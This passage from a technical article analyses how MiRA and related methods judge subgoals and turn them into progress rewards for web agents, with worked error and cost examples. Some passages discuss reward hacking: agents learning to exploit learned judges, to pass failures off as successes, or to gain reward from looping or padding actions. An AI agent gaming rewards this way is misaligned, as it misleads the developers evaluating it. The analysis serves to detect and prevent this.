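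Sol's completion score rose from 67.8 with no reasoning to 94.3 with the most, while the total cost rose by only 32% because screenshots account for most of it. Choosing a smaller model saved more than reducing reasoning effort. Luna at full effort cost about 5 cents per attempt, compared with about 82 cents for Sol. MiRA draws up to 400 new instructions in each of six training phases, which gives up to 2,400 attempts if each instruction is tried once. Judging 2,400 attempts of 55 steps would cost about $120 with Luna or $1,960 with Sol. MiRA's attempts are shorter, so judging them should cost less.

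The study also provides weak evidence that Sol does not favour its own attempts. When Sol judged complete attempts by 14 models, it ranked four others above itself, but a judge could inflate its own score and still not rank itself first.

### Yes/no answers or grades

A judge could also grade each subgoal, for example from 1 to 5, to distinguish an agent that has filled in half a form from one that has not opened it. But the judges in *OSWorld-Pro* had difficulty assessing partial progress even with a yes/no question, and grading requires a finer distinction.

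Lù and colleagues tested one judge that used grades. It was given summaries of how each page had changed, rated the attempt from 1 to 5, and passed it if the rating was at least 4. Its precision was 52.5% and its recall 82.4%. The same language model, Llama 3.3, had 67.7% precision and 79.0% recall when it was given the final page and answered yes or no. Both the input and the form of the answer changed, so the grades may not have caused the lower precision, but the comparison gives no reason to prefer them.

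Repeated yes/no questions provide another kind of grade. Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, evaluate agents that talk to a user and call software tools. Their judge, GPT-4.1, reads the log of the whole conversation and answers one question per subgoal, such as whether the agent enabled Wi-Fi. They ask each question several times and take the majority answer. They also use the share of "yes" answers, z, to measure how much the judge disagrees with itself. For an attempt with K subgoals, the variance of the share completed is

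$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{j=1}^{K}z_j(1-z_j).$$

Suppose a task has four subgoals, and the judge gives the same answer in every call for three of them but returns "yes" for the fourth in three of five calls. Then z is 0.6 for the fourth subgoal, the variance is 0.24/16 = 0.015, and the standard deviation is about 0.12, or half the value of one subgoal.

Chong and colleagues had an agent attempt one airline-booking task 20 times. The judge's answers varied noticeably between repeated calls on only two of the attempts. Those two are worth having a person review. Zero variance does not mean the judge is right, because it can make the same mistake in every call.

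### How small errors accumulate

A method must also specify whether a completion mark is permanent. MiRA treats marks as permanent, since it identifies steps where the cumulative number of completed subgoals rises. Chong and colleagues likewise assume that an agent cannot undo a completed milestone.

Permanent marks make sense for subgoals that describe an event. An agent that opened r/sports at step 2 has done so even if it is on another page at step 10, and a judge that considered only the current page would wrongly withdraw the mark. Other subgoals describe a state that has to last. If the agent adds abishek to the project and later removes him by mistake, the judge should withdraw the mark. In a related case, where an agent restarted a subgoal, the *OSWorld-Pro* annotators used hindsight and marked completion only in the final try.

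Permanent marks also preserve the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge looks at each step separately and has a probability q of wrongly marking a given subgoal as complete. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false mark in n steps is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

With a 2% error rate per step and 55 steps, this is 1 − 0.98^55, or about 67%, so the judge would wrongly mark an unfinished subgoal as done in about two out of three attempts. Over 11 steps, the median length of an attempt in MiRA, the figure would be 20%. The judge can also mark a subgoal too early. If the agent completes one at step 30, there is a 44% chance that the judge has already marked it as done, which makes the progress score too high for the steps in between.

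Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a judge that misreads a page will probably misread it again at the next step if the page has not changed. If the 55 steps covered only 20 different pages and the judge gave the same answer every time it saw the same page, the probability would fall to 33%. That is still high. The error rate per step would have to be under 0.1% to keep the probability below 5% over 55 independent steps.

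This formula does not describe a judge that labels the whole attempt in one call, because that judge does not make 55 separate decisions. The final-status results also suggest that such a judge can do better. Agents left 34.7% of the subgoals in *OSWorld-Pro* incomplete, so even if all of Sol's errors were false marks, they would affect 17% of the incomplete subgoals, well below the formula's 67%.

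### Repeated votes and quoted evidence

A developer who needs step-by-step judging can reduce false marks by asking the judge more than once. The table below continues the example with a 2% error rate and 55 steps. It also assumes that one call recognises a real completion 90% of the time, that the judge gets only one chance to recognise it, and that errors are independent between calls.

| Rule for giving a mark | Calls per step | Unfinished subgoal marked done | Real completion recognised |
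|---|---|---|---|
| One "yes" | 1 | 67% | 90% |
| A "yes", confirmed by a second call | about 1.1 | 2.2% | 81% |
| Majority of three calls | 3 | 6.3% | 97% |
| Three "yes" answers out of three | 3 | 0.04% | 73% |

Confirming each "yes" with a second call adds few calls, because completions occur at roughly one step in nine. A majority vote takes three times as many calls as a single judgment but catches more of the real completions. Requiring a unanimous vote almost eliminates false marks but misses more than a quarter of the completions. A survey of agents for graphical interfaces by Hu and colleagues describes a system called ZeroGUI that uses unanimous votes on screenshots to sharply reduce false positives.

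These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that the calls make independent errors. Calls to the same model with the same page often share a cause of error, such as a misleading comment from the agent. If half of the 2% came from causes that affect every call equally, a majority vote of three would reduce the chance of a false mark over 55 steps only from 67% to 43%, and more votes could not bring it below 42%.

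Wang and colleagues found that the judges' average scores in *OSWorld-Pro* varied by no more than 0.6% over three runs. Voting across runs could still help, because a judge can have the same average while making different mistakes each time. A developer can check this by running the judge several times on the same labelled steps and counting how often the false marks fall on the same steps.

Asking for evidence targets the shared errors, because a judge that relied only on the agent's claim would have nothing to copy from the page. The prompt can require the judge to copy the words on the page that show the subgoal is complete, and an ordinary program can check that those words appear there. For the GitLab task, the copied words might be the line in the member list that contains abishek's name.

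None of these studies measured how many false marks such a check would catch. If it caught three quarters of them, the error rate per step would fall from 2% to 0.5%, and the probability over 55 steps from 67% to 24%. The figures in *OSWorld-Pro* imply a price of about $20 per million output tokens for Sol, so 300 extra tokens of quotations would add less than 1 cent to the 82 cents per attempt. Two further calls would add $1.64 without the caching discount for resending the same input.

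A genuine quotation may not prove that a subgoal is done. In the cereal example, a judge could quote the message confirming that the product was in the cart. The quotation check also fails when the result is visible only in an image, or when a program saves a file without displaying a message. A strict rule would reject real completions in those cases, so the judge needs some other form of evidence.

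### Trained judges and judges that investigate

*Web-Shepherd* (2025) trained a model specifically to evaluate web agents against checklists, whereas MiRA prompts a general-purpose model. One prompt is for writing a short analysis of the task and then a list of the key subgoals. A second is for judging how well the agent's thought and action satisfy each subgoal, with a separate label for each. The agent can use the feedback to revise a proposed action.

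A trained judge can be much smaller than a general model, and its developer can keep it unchanged throughout a project, whereas a company may update or withdraw a proprietary model. But a trained judge needs labelled examples, copies any errors in them, and may do poorly on websites unlike those in its training data. Its judgments may also become less reliable as the agent learns to behave in new ways. Hu and colleagues say that WebRL, the source of MiRA's outcome judge, addresses this by training its judge on the current agent's attempts.

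In the MiRA paper, Wang and colleagues argue that learned models of this kind are often expensive to run and that agents can learn to exploit them, and they present explicit subgoals as more reliable. But MiRA's progress predictor is also a learned model that supplies reward, so the two approaches differ less than this argument suggests.

Prompted and trained judges see only what the agent happened to display, which may not show, for example, whether GitLab accepted a new member. *ProRe* (2025) lets the judge investigate. A general language model, the reasoner, reads the task and writes small probing tasks, such as opening the member list and reporting the names. Separate evaluator agents carry these out in the live environment and report what they find, and the reasoner then gives its verdict. Looking something up is usually easier than changing it, so the evaluators can reliably check tasks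 that the trained agent still fails. Hu and colleagues report that *ProRe* made rewards considerably more precise and raised agents' success rates.

A probe at the end of an attempt can check lasting results, such as who belongs to a project, but it cannot show at which step the agent achieved them. Probing after every step would add many slow interactions with the website and could disrupt the attempt, for example by navigating away from a form the agent was filling in. A practical compromise would be to have a prompted judge mark the step at which each subgoal is completed, and to use a probe at the end to confirm the lasting results.

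Hu and colleagues also describe SmartSnap, which trains the agent to collect screenshots as proof that it has done the task. The judge then reviews a few images instead of a long, noisy record. This saves money, but the agent chooses the evidence and benefits from a favourable verdict.

### Testing a judge before training

GPT-5.6's accuracy on desktop tasks does not establish Gemini-2.5-Pro's accuracy on WebArena. To measure that, a developer needs human labels from the intended websites, and the amount of work depends greatly on what they choose to label.

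Suppose the goal is to show that the judge wrongly marks fewer than 5% of unfinished subgoals as done in 55-step attempts. Testing individual steps would require an error rate below about 0.1% per step. Showing this with 95% confidence would take around 3,200 labeled steps with no false marks. Running the judge over whole attempts and checking its final marks is much easier. If it gives no false marks to 59 unfinished subgoals, each from a different attempt, the same conclusion follows, because a judge with a 5% error rate would pass that test less than 5% of the time.

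The sample should concentrate on subgoals that agents attempted but did not finish, since a judge can look accurate by correctly rejecting subgoals that no agent tried. For completed subgoals, people should also record the step at which the agent finished, because MiRA calculates its progress scores from when the judge marks each subgoal done. A judge may be right about the final status of every subgoal and still mark them done ten steps too early.

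## Turning yes/no marks into progress scores

MiRA has to turn the subgoal judge's completion marks into a single number per step. Asking people or a language model for that number directly often gives poor results. In *Grana* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of reward models for robots, 12 people annotated 100 recorded attempts. Reviewers accepted 96% of the annotations that marked where each subtask ended, but only 76% of those that assigned numerical progress scores, and the scores took more than twice as long to produce.

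*PROGRM* tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the same role. The model estimated what percentage of a task in a phone app was complete. At steps that reached a milestone, its estimates were off by an average of 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1 when it answered immediately, and by 0.18 when it reasoned first. Newer models would probably do better.

### MiRA's rule

Wang and colleagues instead calculate MiRA's scores from the completion marks:

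1. Keep only the attempts that the outcome judge passed.
2. At each step, count the subgoals that the agent has completed so far.
3. Find the *key steps*, where this count rises.
4. Give the start of the attempt a score of 0, and give the step that completes the j-th of K subgoals a score of j/K.
5. Draw a straight line between these points, and extend the last line to the final step of the attempt.

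Let t_j be the step at which the count reaches j, with t_0 = 0. Between t_j and t_{j+1}, the progress score at step t is

$$p_t=\frac{1}{K}\left(j+\frac{t-t_j}{t_{j+1}-t_j}\right).$$

The fraction inside the brackets is the share of the steps between two completions that the agent has already taken.

In the paper's example, a task has three subgoals. The agent completes the first at step 2 and the second at step 4. The judge marks the third as done at step 6, but the agent still has to scroll, check its work and exit, so the attempt ends at step 9.

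- Step 1 is halfway to the first completion, so its score is 0.5/3, or about 0.17.
- Step 3 is halfway between the first and second completions, so its score is 1.5/3 = 0.50.
- Step 7 is three of the five steps from step 4 to the end, so its score is 2.6/3, or about 0.87.

If the last line stopped at step 6, the score would reach 1 there, and the last three steps would gain nothing even though the agent needs them to finish. Extending the line to step 9 gives each of the last five steps a gain of 0.067, but step 6 then scores only 0.80, although the agent has completed every subgoal by that step.

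### Other rules applied to the same attempt

The table compares MiRA's scores with three alternatives. The *PROGRM* row assumes that the attempt matches a five-action recipe at steps 1, 2, 4, 6 and 9, as explained below.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiRA | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Steps elapsed / length | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
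| Fraction of subgoals done | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| *PROGRM* | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Dividing the steps elapsed by the length of the attempt gives a progress score without a judge. But this method gives a useless action the same credit as a decisive one, and can give the same situation very different scores. In *SARM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) found the second problem in recordings of robots folding T-shirts. Flattening the shirt took much longer in some recordings than in others, so a fully flattened shirt could score anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

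MiRA's rule also uses elapsed steps, but only between completions, so the scores of two attempts that have completed the same number of subgoals can differ by at most 1/K. If the completions are evenly spaced and the last one ends the attempt, MiRA's score at each step equals the number of elapsed steps divided by the attempt's length, and the judge's marks add no information.

The fraction of subgoals done depends only on what the agent has already achieved. But this score changes at only three of the nine steps, so an action that prepares the agent to complete a subgoal does not raise it.

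*PROGRM* finds key steps by comparing successful attempts at the same task, on the assumption that the actions they share are the important ones. Suppose one attempt opens the menu, scrolls, clicks "New project", types a name and clicks "Create". Another opens the menu, clicks "New project", types the name, sets the visibility and clicks "Create". Their *longest common subsequence* is the longest list of actions that appears in both in the same order, though other actions may come between them. Here it is: open the menu, click "New project", type the name and click "Create".

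The method divides this length by that of the shorter attempt, giving a similarity of 4/5 = 0.8. It groups attempts whose similarity to one another exceeds 0.6 and stores the actions common to each group as a *recipe*. Typed text need not match exactly, because a separate model measures how similar two texts are. A task can have several recipes if agents have solved it in different ways.

To score another attempt, the method chooses the recipe that the attempt completes most fully. An action that matches the second of four recipe actions scores 2/4, and later steps keep that score until the next match. An attempt that opens the menu, clicks "New project" and then scrolls until it runs out of time would score 0.25, then 0.50 at every remaining step. This rule can score failed attempts, which MiRA's rule excludes.

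The recipes also have weaknesses. They are built from successful attempts, so where the agents had none, the researchers wrote the recipe by hand. If all the successful attempts at a task include a pointless scroll, the scroll becomes a key step. A predictor trained on scores from the recipes had an average error of 0.126 at key steps, compared with 0.036 for one trained on milestones built into the app. This comparison favours the second predictor, because the researchers measured accuracy against the same milestones.

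It is hard to establish which rule is best because progress has no objective true value in tasks that are checked only at the end, as *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) points out. That study instead examines whether progress estimates are higher in successful attempts than in failed ones. MiRA's scores cannot be tested this way directly because they exist only for successful attempts, and Wang and colleagues do not compare the straight line with other rules.

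### What the straight line assumes

**Every subgoal is worth the same.** When the task is to ask for running shoes on a forum, writing the post counts for 0.25, and so does clicking "Submit". In their November revision, Wang and colleagues suggest that future methods account for each subgoal's difficulty.

Chen and colleagues weight each robot subtask by the average share of the recording that it takes up. Over M recordings, the weight of subtask k is

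$$w_k=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{L_{i,k}}{T_i},$$

where L_{i,k} is the time spent on that subtask in recording i and T_i is the length of the whole recording. They still draw a straight line within each subtask. If the weights in MiRA's example were 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the scores at steps 1, 3 and 7 would be 0.10, 0.30 and 0.76.

These weights require many successful recordings of the same task with the same subtasks. That is practical for folding T-shirts but harder for MiRA, where each of the many tasks has its own list. Time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, since finding the right menu may take one click and filling in an easy form may take ten. Cao and colleagues kept equal shares, even for a robot task with up to 18 subtasks.

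The progress score rises by the same amount at every step between two completions. Suppose an agent completes the first of its four subgoals at step 3, scrolls aimlessly five times, and completes the second with a click at step 9. The click raises the score by 0.042, and the five scrolls together raise it by 0.208.

Wang and colleagues limit this problem by filtering the attempts they use to prepare the progress predictor. They keep only successful attempts of fewer than 15 steps and remove any that repeat an identical action more than five times. The five scrolls would pass this filter. The length limit also excludes successes on tasks that take 15 steps or more, and these tasks most need intermediate reward.

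*Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* takes the opposite approach for successful attempts, giving milestone reward only to steps that reach a milestone. The aimless scrolls would get no milestone reward, but neither would useful steps like filling in a form before submitting it. In failed attempts, every step receives a base reward equal to the share of milestones the attempt reached. If it reached two of four, even its idle steps receive 0.5, before the method scales the milestone reward.

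MiRA's score rises at every step of a successful attempt, even when the agent opens the wrong page or deletes text it needs. Robotics researchers have developed several ways to lower a progress score after such mistakes.

When a robot fails at a subtask, Cao and colleagues reset its progress on that subtask but keep the credit for finished ones. A robot halfway through the seventh of nine subtasks scores 6.5/9, or 0.72. If it drops the screw it is inserting, its score falls to 6/9, or 0.67, and rises again when it retries. They point out that marks for completed subtasks alone would not show this failure.

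*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) lowers the score gradually while a mistake lasts. Suppose one stage of a task takes the score from 0.25 to 0.50 over ten steps, a gain of 0.025 per step. After four steps the score is 0.35. If the robot then makes a mistake that lasts two steps, the score falls at the same rate to 0.30. It then rises by 0.05 on each of the remaining four steps, so it still reaches 0.50 at the tenth step.

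These rules also handle only setbacks within the current subtask. *Predictive Long-Horizon Progress Modeling with Action-Aware Quantification* (2026) goes further by recording which action earned each piece of credit and cancelling that credit if the robot later undoes the work.

All three approaches need someone or something to identify mistakes, whereas MiRA's judge marks only completed subgoals. A language model could also mark mistakes on websites, but the judges in *OSWorld-Pro* were much worse at recognising progress within a subgoal than at recognising its completion.

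A trained predictor's progress score can sometimes fall after a setback, even though the scores it was trained on never fall within an attempt. In one successful attempt in *PROGRM*, the agent pressed "back" after a search and then recovered. The predicted progress fell and rose again, probably because the predictor's input included the current screen as well as the earlier actions.

MiRA's score at a step depends on when the agent completes its next subgoal, which is already known when the score is computed. For example, two attempts at a task with four subgoals might be identical for the first five steps, with the first subgoal completed at step 2. If the agent completes the second subgoal at step 6 in one attempt and at step 12 in the other, the score at step 4 is 0.375 in the first and 0.30 in the second, even though the agent has seen and done the same things up to that point.

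The progress predictor receives only the history up to step 4, so it cannot match both scores. If the two outcomes are equally common, its best estimate is the average of the scores, about 0.34. Using the fraction of subgoals done avoids this conflict because both attempts would get 0.25.

Because the formula depends on later steps, it also cannot score a failed attempt. If an agent completes two of four subgoals and then gets stuck, there is no third completion to draw a line towards. Extending the line to a score of 1 at the end would reward the agent for being stuck.

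### The effect of a wrong mark

Suppose an agent completes a task's four subgoals at steps 3, 6, 9 and 12, and the attempt ends at step 12. With correct marks, every step gains 0.25/3, or 0.083. The table shows what happens if the judge marks the third subgoal two steps too early or two steps too late.

| Score at step | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct marks | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
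| Third subgoal marked at step 7 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Third subgoal marked at step 11 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The early mark makes step 7 worth 0.25 instead of 0.083, and each later step worth 0.05. With a shaping weight of 0.3 and a predictor that reproduced these scores exactly, step 7 would earn a progress reward of 0.075 instead of 0.025. Step 9, which actually completed the subgoal, would earn only 0.015.

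The scores still run from 0 to 1, so the error moves credit between steps without changing the total. The error matters most when the judge repeats it across many attempts. If the judge regularly marks a form as submitted when the agent has only filled it in, the predictor will learn to give the filling-in step credit that belongs to the submission step. Occasional errors in both directions would partly cancel out.

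An error about the timing of the last subgoal does no harm if the judge has already marked the others, because the rule uses the end of the attempt instead. But the rule counts marks regardless of which subgoals they belong to. If the judge wrongly marked the fourth subgoal at step 4, the count would be one too high from then on, and the score at step 6 would be 0.75 instead of 0.50.

*Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* prevents this kind of error by checking each action only against the next unfinished milestone. However, one missed milestone then blocks all the later ones, whereas it would lower MiRA's count by only one.

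### Cases the formula leaves open

The formula assumes that the agent completes subgoals one at a time. But an agent checking its latest order might open an account page that already shows the order, completing both "Go to order history" and "Identify most recent order" with one click. Suppose these are the second and third subgoals, and the agent completes the first at step 3 and these two at step 6. The formula then divides by zero between the second and third completions and gives step 6 two scores, 0.50 and 0.75.

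One solution is to let the score jump at step 6, so that steps 4 and 5 each gain 0.083 and step 6 gains 0.333. Another is to draw a single line from 0.25 to 0.75, so that each of the three steps gains 0.167. The jump gives more credit to the click that completed both subgoals but makes the scores less smooth.

The same problem arises when a subgoal is already complete at the start, for example when the agent begins on the page it was supposed to open. Wang, Niu and colleagues give credit for such stages immediately, so a robot whose parcel is already centred starts with the credit for centring it. The equivalent in MiRA would be to start the attempt at 0.25 if one of four subgoals is already complete.

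Missing marks are a more serious gap because, with a recall of 0.60, about two in five successful attempts lack at least one. Suppose the judge misses the second subgoal in the earlier example, so the count reaches 1 at step 3, 2 at step 9 and only 3 at step 12. A developer could handle this in three ways:

- Leave the final score at 0.75. The predictor would then learn that a finished task is only three quarters complete.
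- Extend the last line to 1. Steps 4 to 9 would each gain 0.042, and steps 10 to 12 would each gain 0.167, so the closing steps would receive four times as much credit as the steps before them.
- Discard the attempt. This avoids distorted scores but loses a large share of the successes.

Wang and colleagues do not specify which of these they use. Extending the line fits their aim best, since they want the score to keep rising until the agent finishes the task. It would also do less damage if the judge missed the third subgoal instead, because the last line would then run from 0.50 at step 6 to 1 at step 12. Those scores would be correct in this example only because the completions are evenly spaced.

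Discarding attempts would also bias the training data. It would contain fewer successes by routes that the subgoal list doesn't cover, so the predictor might score those routes too low.

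## Training a model to predict the progress scores

MiRA's formula depends on when the agent completes its next subgoal, so it can score a step only after a successful attempt has ended. The progress predictor takes only the instruction and the history so far as input, so it can score any step of any attempt, including a failed one.

A predictor is also much faster than a prompted judge. In the phone app used by *PROGRM*, a predictor built on the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B took 0.05 seconds per call. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 5.7 seconds when it answered immediately and 8.5 seconds when it reasoned first. At those speeds, scoring each step of 2,400 11-step attempts would take 22 minutes with the predictor and 63 hours with Claude reasoning first, though a developer could run many calls in parallel.

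MiRA saves less than this, because Gemini still judges new successful attempts in every training phase to give the predictor fresh scores to train on. For MiRA, being able to score failed attempts matters more than speed.

### MiRA's data and training

Wang and colleagues collected attempts at 1,237 tasks from WebRL's Llama3-8B agent and from an agent trained by reinforcement learning without subgoals. They kept only successful attempts that took fewer than 15 steps and had no long repetition, then scored them with the subgoal judge and the formula. They do not report how many attempts remained after filtering.

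The predictor is Gemma-12B with a small extra network, called an output head, that turns the model's internal representation of the text into one number, x. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), then maps x to a score between 0 and 1. The input is the instruction, all earlier actions and the current page. It leaves out the subgoal list, so the predictor has to infer from the instruction which intermediate results count. It also leaves out earlier pages, so if the agent clicked "Submit" three steps ago and got an error message, the input may contain no sign of the error.

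Training minimises the mean squared error over all N steps in the data,

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(P_i-p_i\right)^2,$$

where P_i is the predicted score and p_i the score from the formula. Wang and colleagues make three passes over the data with a learning rate 20 times the agent's, on the grounds that fitting gradual scores needs stronger updates. They keep updating the predictor during reinforcement learning, using successful attempts by the current agent. This helps because the first batch of data came from other agents, which may take different routes.

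### Why judge errors sometimes cancel out

A predictor trained with squared error learns the average score for each input. Suppose the same input occurs n times in the data with scores p_1 to p_n, whose average is p̄. If the predictor outputs c, its mean squared error on that input is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c-p_i)^2=(c-\bar p)^2+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-\bar p)^2.$$

The last term does not depend on c, so the error is smallest when c equals the average score. If the scores are 0.30, 0.30 and 0.60, predicting the average, 0.40, gives an error of 0.02, while predicting the most common score, 0.30, gives an error of 0.03. The same long web history almost never occurs twice, so in practice the predictor averages the scores of histories it treats as similar.

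This averaging removes some of the judge's mistakes. In the earlier example, an agent completes four subgoals at steps 3, 6, 9 and 12. The table shows what the predictor would learn from many such attempts if the judge marked the third subgoal correctly, made occasional errors in both directions, or always marked it two steps early.

| Marks for the third subgoal | Score at step 9 | Gain at step 7 | Gain at step 9 |
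|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 0.75 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 10% two steps early, 10% two steps late | 0.75 | 0.097 | 0.077 |
| Always two steps early | 0.85 | 0.250 | 0.050 |

Occasional errors make one in five scores at step 9 wrong by 0.10, but the average of 100 such scores is typically off by about 0.004. The gains are slightly wrong because marking a subgoal complete too early distorts step 7 more than marking it too late. More data does not reduce a consistent error, such as treating a filled-in form as submitted.

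Even random errors in the scores cancel only if the predictor averages over them instead of memorising them. A model with 12 billion parameters that sees each example three times could memorise some individual scores along with their errors. Testing on tasks absent from training would reveal memorisation, and *PROGRM* divided its data by task for that purpose. Wang and colleagues do not report their predictor's error on new tasks.

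### Learning from failed attempts

*PROGRM* trains its predictor with cross-entropy instead of squared error. For a label p and a prediction P, the loss is

$$-p\log P-(1-p)\log(1-P).$$

This loss is also smallest, on average, when the prediction equals the average label, so with enough data the two losses lead to the same scores. They differ in how quickly they correct a bad prediction near 0 or 1. If the predictor outputs 0.02 and the label is 0.50, the gradient with respect to x is about 25 times as large for cross-entropy as for squared error, because the squared-error gradient is multiplied by the sigmoid's slope, which is nearly zero there.

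The choice of data matters more. *PROGRM* kept failed attempts because its recipes can score them. It used 5,729 successful and 4,709 failed attempts, and sampled the failed steps so that both groups contributed about 80,000 steps. It created some of the failures by pairing one task's instruction with the actions from another, or by letting an agent act at random.

The next table compares the resulting predictors with prompted Claude and with an outcome judge trained on the same attempts. The key-step error is the average gap between the predicted progress and the app's own milestones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

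| Model | Key-step error | Average score at the last step | Failed attempts passed as successful | Seconds per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, immediate answer | 0.638 | 0.000 | – | 5.725 |
| Claude, with reasoning | 0.177 | 0.593 | – | 8.531 |
| Trained outcome judge | 0.171 | 0.595 | 33 of 62 | 0.050 |
| Predictor trained on recipes | 0.126 | 0.846 | 11 of 61 | 0.050 |
| Predictor trained on milestones | 0.036 | 0.842 | 2 of 57 | 0.050 |

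Progress labels seem to have made the models better at recognising failure, although the labels don't directly record success. Precision rose from 71% for the outcome judge to 89% and 98% for the two predictors. The comparison is not quite even, because each model probably judged attempts by the agent trained with it. The number of successes in each test matches that agent's results. The outcome judge's agent may therefore have learned to produce failures that its judge would accept as successes.

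The higher average scores at the last step reflect partial credit. If about 60% of the attempts succeeded and scored close to 1, the failed ones averaged about 0.6. In one failed attempt, the predictor gave credit for two useful actions and its score then stayed below 1, while the outcome judge rejected the whole attempt.

The researchers did not train a version without failed attempts, so the table does not show how much the failures contributed.

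### Do irrelevant subgoals lose their influence?

In the March version of the MiRA paper, Wang and colleagues argued that a subgoal unrelated to success would do little harm. They wrote that its influence "naturally diminishes" because the regression residual, the gap between the predicted and actual scores after training, stays high.

This argument fails because the residual depends on how well the input predicts the *progress score*, and every attempt in the data succeeded. Suppose a task has two subgoals among its four that agents complete at these rates:

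| Subgoal | Successful attempts that complete it | Failed attempts that complete it | Success rate after completing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the help page | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 50% |
| Submit the form | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 90% |

Attempts that open the help page succeed half the time, the same rate as attempts overall, so opening it makes no difference, whereas submitting the form is strongly associated with success. But each subgoal is completed in 90 of the 100 successful attempts, so no training method could identify which one matters from those attempts alone.

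The predictor's residual would be low for the help page because the click appears in the list of actions. Opening the page would raise the score by about 0.25, as much as submitting the form. With a shaping weight of 0.3, that increase would earn a reward of about 0.075.

A high residual would not reliably solve the problem either, because the reward formula does not contain the residual. When the input doesn't show whether the agent has completed a subgoal, averaging flattens the rise in the score. But this also happens with important subgoals, such as one whose result never appears on the page.

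In the November version, Wang and colleagues omit this argument and acknowledge that the extra reward can change what the agent learns. They still train only on successful attempts because failed ones contain detours and often end early. This ensures that high scores come from routes that have led to success at least once, but it does not show which parts of a route were necessary.

The earlier test, with an AUROC of 0.84, is better evidence that the subgoals matter because it included failed attempts. But it tested whole lists, and a list can predict success well even if one of its subgoals is useless. A developer could have the judge mark failed attempts too, then compare the success rates of attempts that completed each subgoal and attempts that didn't. This comparison would still be imperfect, since attempts that get far tend to be more likely to complete any given subgoal, whether or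 not it matters.

### Scoring attempts that are going wrong

During reinforcement learning, the predictor also has to score the agent's failed attempts, but it was not trained on any. The agent solves 30.9% of the test tasks when reinforcement learning begins, so if the training tasks are about as hard, roughly 70% of its attempts will fail at first.

The beginning of a failed attempt often resembles the beginning of a successful one, so the predictor's scores for early steps may be reasonable, but its scores for later steps are more doubtful. MiRA's filters remove long attempts and repeated actions, which are typical of agents that get stuck. A quarter of the trained agent's attempts last 17 steps or more, longer than any in the predictor's initial data. The predictor's updates during training do not fill this gap because they also use only successful attempts.

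Wang and colleagues do not test the predictor on failed attempts, so the risk is an inference from how they chose the data. If the score rose by 0.02 with every repeated click, an agent could gain 0.40 of progress from 20 useless clicks. Their results are somewhat reassuring because the share of runs that got stuck fell from about 33% before MiRA training to about 21% after it. Large rewards for looping would probably have prevented that fall, although other parts of the training also affected it.

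One way to check the predictor directly is to have the subgoal judge mark a sample of failed attempts and look at the predicted scores after the last completed subgoal. If an agent completed two of four subgoals and then got stuck, its score should stay between 0.50 and 0.75. *PROGRM*'s mismatched attempts can also test the predictor. If it is given the instruction to create a GitLab project but the actions for posting on a forum, the score should stay near 0.

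### Progress or just the number of actions?

The predictor could also get fairly good results by counting the actions in its input, because progress scores rise from 0 to 1 over the steps of every attempt.

Research on video shows how easily this can happen. De Boer, van Gemert and colleagues (2023), in *Is there progress in activity progress prediction?*, tested neural networks that estimate how much of an activity, such as making pancakes, a video has shown so far. They compared the networks with a baseline that ignores the images. For frame t, it gives the average progress at that frame in all N_t training videos that last at least that long:

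$$\hat p(t)=\frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i:\,T_i\ge t}p_{i,t},$$

where T_i is the length of video i and p_{i,t} its progress at frame t. On two of three datasets, no network beat this baseline. The researchers also replaced the images with random noise. Networks with a memory could then only count frames, yet on those two datasets they did as well as with the real video or better, apart from one network on one of the datasets. On the third, recordings of gallbladder surgery, the images helped, but only two networks beat the baseline, and only slightly.

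These networks were much weaker than current language models, and their labels measured only elapsed time. A web page also often shows clearly what the agent has done. The study is therefore a reason to test whether MiRA's predictor counts, but it is not evidence that it does.

The same baseline works for web agents. Suppose the training data contain equal numbers of attempts with 5, 8, 11 and 14 steps, and the subgoals are evenly spaced. At step 4 the scores are 0.80, 0.50, 0.36 and 0.29, so the baseline predicts their average, 0.49, with a mean error of 0.16. A predictor with the same error at that step would have learned nothing useful from the page. To be worth using, a predictor should do clearly better than the baseline on new tasks, especially at steps where the agent completes a subgoal.

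MiRA's length filter would make counting steps particularly harmful. The longest attempts it keeps have 14 steps, so any attempt in the initial data that reaches step 14 ends there with a score of 1. A predictor that relied on the step count would give a score close to 1 to any agent still working at step 14, even one stuck on the first page.

A developer can test whether the predictor is counting actions by adding pairs of actions that leave the page unchanged, such as scrolling down and then up. If ten such actions raise the score by as much as a whole subgoal, the predictor is counting them. *PROGRM* used similar padding to create extra successful attempts for training. Its recipes usually give padding no credit, so these attempts teach the predictor to ignore it. MiRA's straight line would give the same padding some credit.

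### Predicting the chance of success instead

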